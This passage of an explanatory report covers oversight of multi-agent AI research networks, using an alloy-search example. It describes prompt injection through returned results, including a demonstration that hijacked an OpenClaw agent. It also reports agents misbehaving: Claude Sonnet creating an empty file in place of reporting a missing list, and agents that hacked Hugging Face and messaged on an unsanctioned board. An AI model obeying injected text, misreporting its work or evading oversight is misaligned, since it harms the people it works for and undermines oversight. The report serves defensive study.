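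The grant should therefore state whether a test that has started may finish, since stopping halfway could ruin the sample. It should also state whether the service stops or continues when it can't reach the university's records. Stopping leaves the machine idle during a network fault, while continuing means the researcher's cut has no effect until the connection returns. Continuing may be reasonable for a simulation, but it would be hard to justify for a test that destroys the last sample. No check can recover time already used, so if the researcher had made the cut after the sixth test, she would already have been two hours over the new limit.

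### The zone of indifference

Authority can narrow correctly at every step of a chain while the original purpose gets lost. Suppose the researcher needs an alloy for a part that will heat up and cool down many times a day, but she asks the orchestrator only for alloys that stay strong at 1,000 °C. The orchestrator requests strength tests at that temperature, and the instrument service heats each sample once and pulls it. Each request is reasonable and within the limits, but the results don't show whether repeated heating would crack the alloy.

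Tomašev and colleagues explain such failures with the term "zone of indifference", which in the study of organisations means the range of instructions a person carries out without thinking critically. They argue that safety training and system instructions define this zone for current AI models, so a model complies unless a request clearly breaks a rule. In a long chain, each agent can then pass on a small mismatch of intent that no one questions.

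A direct test would be to give a chain of agents a permitted request that conflicts with the stated purpose, and count how many object. Reid and colleagues cite related evidence from Barrak, who studied a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This fits the idea, but it doesn't show whether the later agents missed the errors or noticed them and complied anyway.

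Reid and colleagues also describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. These models are now old, and a single incident can't show how common the problem is. In the more recent study by Kirgis and colleagues, orchestrators told to double-check caught all five false reports from their sub-agents. Such instructions may help, but questioning a sub-agent's report is different from challenging a request from an agent higher in the chain.

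Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous in context. An agent can do this only if it knows the purpose of the request. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes delegation tokens that carry a statement of intent along with the permitted actions and an expiry time. With that statement, the instrument service might recognize that one heating isn't enough for a part that heats up many times a day. It would still need to know some metallurgy, and the laboratory would learn more about what the researcher is building. Prakash's tokens require a reason, but this is a weaker safeguard because any text that isn't blank passes the check.

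### Instructions hidden in returned results

Unintended instructions can also come back up the chain inside a result. The services' replies share a record with the researcher's request, and the orchestrator's model may not reliably tell instructions from data. If a literature summary contains an instruction to send the project's files to some address, the model may treat it as part of its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An honest literature service could unknowingly pass on an instruction that someone hid in a paper, and the hidden text can be completely invisible to people (Fortune, 2026).

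The attacker in this case has no access to the computing cluster but gets the orchestrator to misuse its own access. This is known as the confused deputy problem. An agent that acts under the researcher's identity, as in Pegasus AI Studio, could misuse any of her privileges that the software doesn't block.

The best-known count of such attempts comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reported 506 injection attempts in the 72 hours from 28 to 31 January 2026. These made up about 2.2% of the 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments they examined. According to Reid and colleagues, 60 of the attempts were duplicate posts from one source. The researchers counted attempts, not successes, so we can't tell from this figure how many agents obeyed.

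Other counts are much higher. In a student paper, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) found 13,799 injections in 137,014 items, or about 10%. The paper gives a rate of 18.85% for a smaller sample, but the published counts for that sample work out at 8.8%. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a broader category than prompt injection. The rate depends on the sample and the definition, but the counts show that people will try prompt injection when agents read text from strangers.

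*Lessons from Moltbook*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how one bot's output becomes another bot's input, which also happens in a research network. But on Moltbook one operator can cheaply run many agents and deny owning them, while a research network usually has known providers with contracts and keys. Its orchestrators also request particular information instead of reading an endless feed. Attempted attacks should therefore be rarer, and the 2.2% figure is not an estimate for research networks. A successful attack could do more damage, though, because a research orchestrator may have unpublished data and access to a cluster. A research network is more like Moltbook if it searches open material or, like the public OpenAaaS hub, lets agents register themselves.

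Narrow permissions limit the damage even when the model follows a hidden instruction. If the orchestrator's program can contact only the services on a fixed list, an upload to any other address fails. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used an injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's bot. A fixed list of connections would probably have prevented this.

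Another defence is to separate data from instructions. Reid and colleagues describe a quarantined agent that reads and paraphrases untrusted text but has no permission to act. A stricter version would pass on only set fields, like AgentCo-Op's typed artifacts, so the model that controls the cluster would never receive the original text. This protects the orchestrator's actions better than its conclusions, because a false strength value would still fit its field. It could also lose useful information, such as a warning that the evidence covers only cast alloys, if no one had created a field for it.

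Reid and colleagues also describe a design in which a planning agent writes a script to process the data but never handles the data itself. Special software runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going to unauthorised destinations. This design is a poor fit for research like the alloy search, which depended on reading one result before choosing the next step.

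### What the checks cost

The framework is largely untested. Tomašev and colleagues present their protocol changes as illustrations and report no experiments. Prakash's software shows that the rule on narrowing authority works in code, but he tested it on one laptop, with only ten runs that used a real language model to delegate a task. He did not test whether bidding finds better laboratories or whether contract-first decomposition produces better research.

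Checking permissions takes much less time than checking results. In Prakash's ten runs, creating, passing on and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. An expert review of a test plan takes far longer, but it is worth paying for if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than its cost, where *p* is the chance that the plan is wrong, *d* is the chance that the expert notices, and *L* is the loss the expert would prevent. With a 10% chance of a bad plan, a 50% chance of catching it and $5,000 of testing at risk, the review is worth up to $250. With $20 of computing at risk, it is worth up to $1. Tomašev and colleagues worry that only some users could afford strong checks. They want a minimum level of reliability for all users and mandatory checks for certain kinds of task.

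Narrow grants also make agents less flexible. If one of the two alloys cracks while the laboratory is preparing it, the instrument service has no permission to test a third. This is less of a problem if the orchestrator keeps some authority in reserve. Before the researcher's cut, the orchestrator had six other alloys and four spare hours, so it could have issued another grant without contacting her. Only an alloy outside its list of eight would have needed her approval. If she gets too many such requests, she may start approving them without reading them, so Tomašev and colleagues would reserve them for uncertain or high-stakes decisions.

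Permissions also can't make an agent use its authority well. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that an AI delegate is a probabilistic system, not a script that does the same thing every time. Prakash states that his tokens don't prevent harmful use of permitted tools. The instrument service could stay within its ten hours and still use all of them heating each sample only once. To prevent that, someone who knows what the part is for would have to read the test plan before testing starts, and one person can review only a limited number of plans.

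## The Gradient Institute framework: oversight and accountability across organisations

The researcher can read the test plan only if the laboratory shows it to her. If her own university ran the pulling machine, she could also open the instrument service's logs, change its instructions or switch it off. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute classify networks of agents by which rules the agents share and which organisation can see and correct a failure.

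### Three tiers

A system's tier depends on the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents and accept common rules. An open environment has no common authority, and an agent may have to deal with unknown agents.

| Tier | Basis for trust | Who can correct a failure | The alloy search at this tier |
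|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation set up every agent itself | That organisation | The university runs the orchestrator and all three services |
| Federated governance | Shared rules bind every participant | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them | The university and three providers sign an agreement |
| Open environment | Whatever an agent can verify for itself | Each organisation for its own agents, with voluntary cooperation for the rest | The orchestrator picks an unknown literature agent from a public directory |

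The alloy search belongs in the second tier if the university, the literature institute, the industrial laboratory and the computing centre have agreed on rules. Reid and colleagues divide these rules into two layers. The agreement layer is a contract that covers each participant's duties, the meaning of key terms, and disputes. The infrastructure layer is the shared technology, such as message formats, identities and logs. They compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

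Four organisations that all use A2A can exchange messages, but without an agreement, none of them has to answer questions about a failed task. The public OpenAaaS hub, where agents can register themselves, may therefore be closer to the third tier than to the second. Reid and colleagues place customers in the open tier if a business can't authenticate them or rely on them to follow its terms.

The contract also has to define terms that the message format leaves vague. For example, in a field named "temperature", the literature service might enter the temperature at which an alloy was tested, while the orchestrator reads it as the highest temperature the alloy can withstand. An automatic format check would not catch the mismatch.

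### How a system changes tier

An organisation can move to a different tier without changing its own agents. Suppose the industrial laboratory built its query service for people who type questions into a web page. Once a customer connects an agent to that page, the laboratory is part of a multi-agent system and may not know it. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place such services under singular governance because they run only one agent themselves.

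An agent can also leave the agreed system while it works. For example, the literature agent might suggest continuing at a different web address. If the orchestrator connects, it may be dealing with software that no participant has approved. Work also leaves the system if the institute subcontracts part of its search to an agent outside the agreement. That link is in the open tier even though the university's contract with the institute still holds. The university would probably learn of this only if the contract required the institute to disclose it.

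The tiers can also apply within a single institution. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, so two departments with separate administrators and budgets may need federated rules. A system's tier depends on where and with whom an organisation lets its agents work, so a more capable model does not by itself change the tier.

Each step away from singular governance reduces what the university can do about a failure such as the misread 1,000 kelvin. If it ran everything, it could correct every copy itself. In the second tier, it can stop its own orchestrator and delete its own copy, but the institute has to correct the service, and the computing centre decides whether to refund the wasted hours. If the orchestrator has already sent unpublished compositions to the laboratory, the university can't take them back. In the third tier, the university may not know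 whom to ask for a correction.

Reid and colleagues therefore sort the possible controls by who can apply them. Nobody can currently apply some of them. For example, open environments need a widely trusted issuer of agent identities, and none exists. The closest comparison they find is Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates used for secure connections to websites.

### Tracing one wrong alloy

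Suppose the researcher recommends an alloy from her search, and six weeks later a test shows that it is far too weak at 1,000 °C. The literature service had misread 1,000 kelvin as 1,000 °C. The simulations did not catch the error because they checked only whether the alloy was stable at 1,000 °C, not how strong it was. Investigators begin with the orchestrator's log and work back through the three providers.

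| Log | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| University | The orchestrator received a summary, wrote a filter and chose the alloy | How the service arrived at the strength in the summary |
| Literature institute | The service read four papers for "client 31" and completed the task | Whom client 31 was working for and how it used the summary |
| Industrial laboratory | The holder of an access key requested titanium-rich alloys and got sixty rows | Where the filter came from |
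| Computing centre | A shared university account ran five jobs, which all finished | Which agent submitted the jobs, and for which search |

Every entry is accurate, but the records are hard to match up because each provider lists the university under a different name. If the shared account ran jobs for three searches that afternoon, the investigators can't be sure which five jobs belong to this one. If the providers' clocks differ by a few minutes, the database query could appear to come before the summary that prompted it. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. An OpenAaaS hub's log could link some of these tasks, but not all of the steps behind them.

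The institute's own log is also incomplete, because it shows which papers the service read but not what the service took from them. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents log their interpretation of each input as well as the input itself. With an entry such as "strength measured at 1,000 °C, third paper", a metallurgist could check the figure against that paper in a minute. Without such entries, she would have to check every number in the summary against all four papers.

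Finding the agent that caused a failure doesn't establish who is accountable for it. One obstacle is a shared account like the computing centre's, which identifies the university but no particular person or agent. Records can also leave accountability unclear when an agent serves several people without noting whose task it is doing, or when nobody has linked the agent's identity to an owner.

### What better records would show

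Reid and colleagues propose three remedies for the broken chain. A shared identity layer gives each running agent an identifier that any participant can trace to an accountable organisation. Each organisation also signs its own segment of the log with a secret key, so others can verify the signature but can't forge it. The segments then go into a common log that reveals later changes.

One common way to build such a log is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short string that a program computes from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

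*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>n</sub> is the entry, *h*<sub>n</sub> is its fingerprint and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone alters entry 12, its fingerprint and all later ones change. The log's operator could try to hide the change by recomputing them all, but a participant who had saved the old fingerprint of entry 40 would notice that it no longer matched.

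| Record | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity layer | Which agent sent a request and which organisation answers for it | Whether the agent did its work well |
| Signed log segments | What each organisation committed to as its account of events | Whether that account is true |
| Tamper-evident log | Whether anyone has changed an entry since it went in | Whether someone left an entry out |

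In the alloy case, these records would connect the summary, the filter, the sixty rows and the five jobs. They would also stop the institute from denying that its service had reported a strength at 1,000 °C. But the institute's signature wouldn't show that the temperature was right, so someone would still have to check it against the paper. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about blockchains, which are ledgers that many parties maintain together, in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. A blockchain can make identities, permissions and histories verifiable across organisations, but it can't show whether an agent reasoned correctly or retrieved true information.

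Missing entries are easier to find if both sides of an exchange keep records. If the orchestrator signs for a summary that the institute never recorded sending, their records won't match. But two organisations that both wanted to hide an exchange could still leave it out of their records.

A shared log of full task descriptions would also let the industrial laboratory see what the researcher was looking for. The participants could avoid this by putting only fingerprints in the common log and keeping the text on their own machines until a dispute requires it. They would then have to agree how long to keep the text, because nobody can recover a deleted file from its fingerprint. An OpenAaaS hub keeps result files for only seven days by default, but in this example the alloy fails after six weeks.

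### How much did each agent contribute?

A complete record still doesn't show how much each agent contributed to an outcome. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate this by changing agents and measuring how the team's results change. They can remove an agent, give it a different model, improve its instructions, or ask a language model to judge what would have happened without it. They also have to choose whether to change agents one at a time or in combinations.

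The simplest method, leave-one-out, changes only one agent. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could be changed. These methods can assign blame differently. Suppose the orchestrator received the wrong temperature from both the literature service and an old saved skill, and either would have been enough to produce the bad filter. Correcting only one source does not prevent the failure, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, as if neither had contributed. The Shapley method corrects the sources one after the other, and the second correction prevents the failure. Each source comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

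In the experiments, the two methods usually ranked agents in a similar order, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the type of change. Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens. It did much worse on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.50, because removing either agent made little difference while the other was there.

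Asking a language model to predict how a team would have done without one of its agents took little computation but was unreliable. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed. More capable models were not consistently better. This is a problem for investigators who work across organisations. They can't remove the industrial laboratory's agent and rerun the search without the laboratory's help, and asking a model is the method that needs no rerun.

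The measure of success also affects the result. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time. A new model for the "specialist" slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the team's ethics score more than any other replacement. Replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An agent could therefore look harmful or useful depending on whether the investigator replaced its model or removed the agent.

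These experiments measured average performance over many tasks on systems the researchers controlled, so they can't show who was to blame for one bad alloy. But they give organisations a reason to agree on a method before anything goes wrong, because after a failure each would have an incentive to prefer the calculation that gave its own agent the lowest score.

### How much can one person review?

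In management, a supervisor's span of control is the number of people who report to them. For agents, one practical limit on this number is the time people have for review. Suppose each of the university's orchestrators completes 20 tasks a day, an automatic check flags one task in ten, and a person needs six minutes to review each flagged task. Each orchestrator then requires 12 minutes of review a day, so someone with two hours available can supervise ten. Supervising fifty would take ten hours.

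This calculation leaves out the tasks that the check doesn't flag. Suppose four of the 200 tasks contain a serious error and the check flags three of them. Then 17 of the 20 flagged tasks are false alarms, and the fourth error is among the 180 tasks that nobody reads. If the reviewer spent another hour reading ten of those at random, she would have less than a 6% chance of reading the faulty one.

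People also review less carefully as the number of requests grows. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated output, tire of repeated approvals and eventually lose the skills to judge the work. They suggest a fixed limit on each reviewer's load. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or undo its actions, and should keep making some decisions themselves so that they stay in practice.

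An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in the queue. If a metallurgist finds nine out of ten when she has plenty of time but only five on a normal afternoon, her workload is probably causing her to miss four errors in ten. With four organisations, each may also review only its own agents' work. The institute could approve a summary and the university could approve a filter without anyone checking that the filter follows from the summary.

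### Seeing the whole system

A participant can watch all of its own agents and still miss a pattern that spans the network. If forty universities each got one weak alloy because of the faulty literature service, each might attribute it to bad luck. They would find the common cause only by comparing their cases.

Agents can also cause problems collectively even when each behaves reasonably. If forty orchestrators read the same promising paper, they may all submit simulations of the same alloys the next morning. Each stays within its own limit, but together they fill the computing centre's queue and delay everyone's work.

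Reid and colleagues recommend detecting such patterns through shared incident reports and monitoring that combines data from all participants. The monitoring system could trigger a circuit breaker, an automatic slowdown or pause, when total demand passes a threshold. They suggest keeping the exact threshold secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it.

Whoever runs the monitor could learn a lot about everyone's research, so the agreement would have to limit what the monitor collects. Failure counts for each service and version would be enough to expose the faulty literature service without revealing any compositions. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks on the Swift payments network improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial makes the idea more plausible for research, although fraud detection has clearer examples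 of failure to learn from than an alloy search does.

A single operator should have a better view, but it can still lose control of how its agents interact. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the research organisation METR published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents, all run by one company, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board when they should have been isolated.

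METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether copies of a model colluded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In the alloy network, investigators would need access to four organisations. Unless the agreement already granted that access, they might spend much of that time negotiating for it.

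### Testing the network together

Each organisation in the alloy search can test its own agent, but no single organisation can test how the agents work together. The university can't install the literature agent on its own machines or inspect its instructions, and the institute doesn't know how the orchestrator will use a summary. Even if every agent passes its own tests, the orchestrator may still turn an ambiguous summary into a bad filter.

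Reid and colleagues propose joint tests in a shared environment that resembles real use but can't affect real work. The agreement would require each organisation to take part with its own agent, and every organisation would see the results. The industrial laboratory could supply an invented table with the same structure as its confidential one. The testers would introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a late reply or two contradictory results. In one test, they could change a strength at 1,000 kelvin to one at 1,000 °C and see whether any agent objected before the final recommendation.

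One run wouldn't be enough, because the same agents can behave differently each time. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, the testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. If each of the four agents has three versions in use, there are 81 combinations, and testing each one 59 times would take 4,779 runs. The organisations would probably test only the combinations they intended to use, and repeat some tests whenever an agent changed.

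If the other organisations refuse to take part in a joint test, the university can build stand-ins for their agents. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid because the result depends on the university's assumptions. If nobody at the university had thought about kelvin, the stand-in for the literature agent would probably never confuse the units.

Reid and colleagues propose a range of controls but report no experiments of their own to show that they work. They leave each organisation to choose among the controls and don't claim that the list is complete. There is also little practical experience to draw on, because few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents with one another, and companies seldom publish the failures they catch internally. Some of the controls, such as digital signatures and the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, are well established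 elsewhere. But the team in AI Village already had one of the suggested protections, a mix of models from different companies, and the invented contact list still spread.

### Who is liable?

Reid and colleagues leave questions of law to legal scholars and regulators. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), Gabison and Xian analyse liability using principal-agent theory, which studies what can go wrong when one party (the principal) has another act on its behalf. They argue that greater agent autonomy is one source of liability, and that other disruptions to this relationship can also lead to incidents. They acknowledge that many of these issues have not yet appeared in real cases, and expect most incidents to come from the most common uses in each industry.

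Both kinds of issue in their title can occur in the alloy search. If the literature service misreads a temperature, investigators can trace the harm to one agent and the institute that runs it. Other harm may arise only from the combination of agents. Suppose the orchestrator calculates an alloy's strength by multiplying three figures, each from a different provider whose contract allows an error of 5%. If all three are 5% too high, the result is 1.05³, or about 1.16, times the true value. An alloy reported at 400 MPa would then have a strength of about 345 MPa, even though every provider met its contract.

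Arguably, the university is responsible because its orchestrator ignored the combined margin of error. That rule would be reasonable, but the parties should agree on it beforehand. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake. The agreement might make whoever combines the figures responsible for the total error, and each provider responsible for its own figure.

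The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties to organisations according to their role in the supply chain. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system for logging and human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and retain any logs it controls for at least six months.

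Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Article 25 also transfers the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or who changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

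Most of this probably wouldn't apply to the alloy search, because "high-risk" mainly covers safety components of regulated products and listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act also doesn't determine who pays for a failed part, which depends on contracts and liability law. Still, its division of duties could be a model for a research agreement, particularly the requirement that suppliers provide the information others need to meet their own duties.

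The Act also exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because the exemption depends on a system's purpose, a literature agent that the institute built only for research would probably be exempt. A general-purpose coding agent that the university uses as its orchestrator would not become exempt just because a scientist used it to look for alloys.
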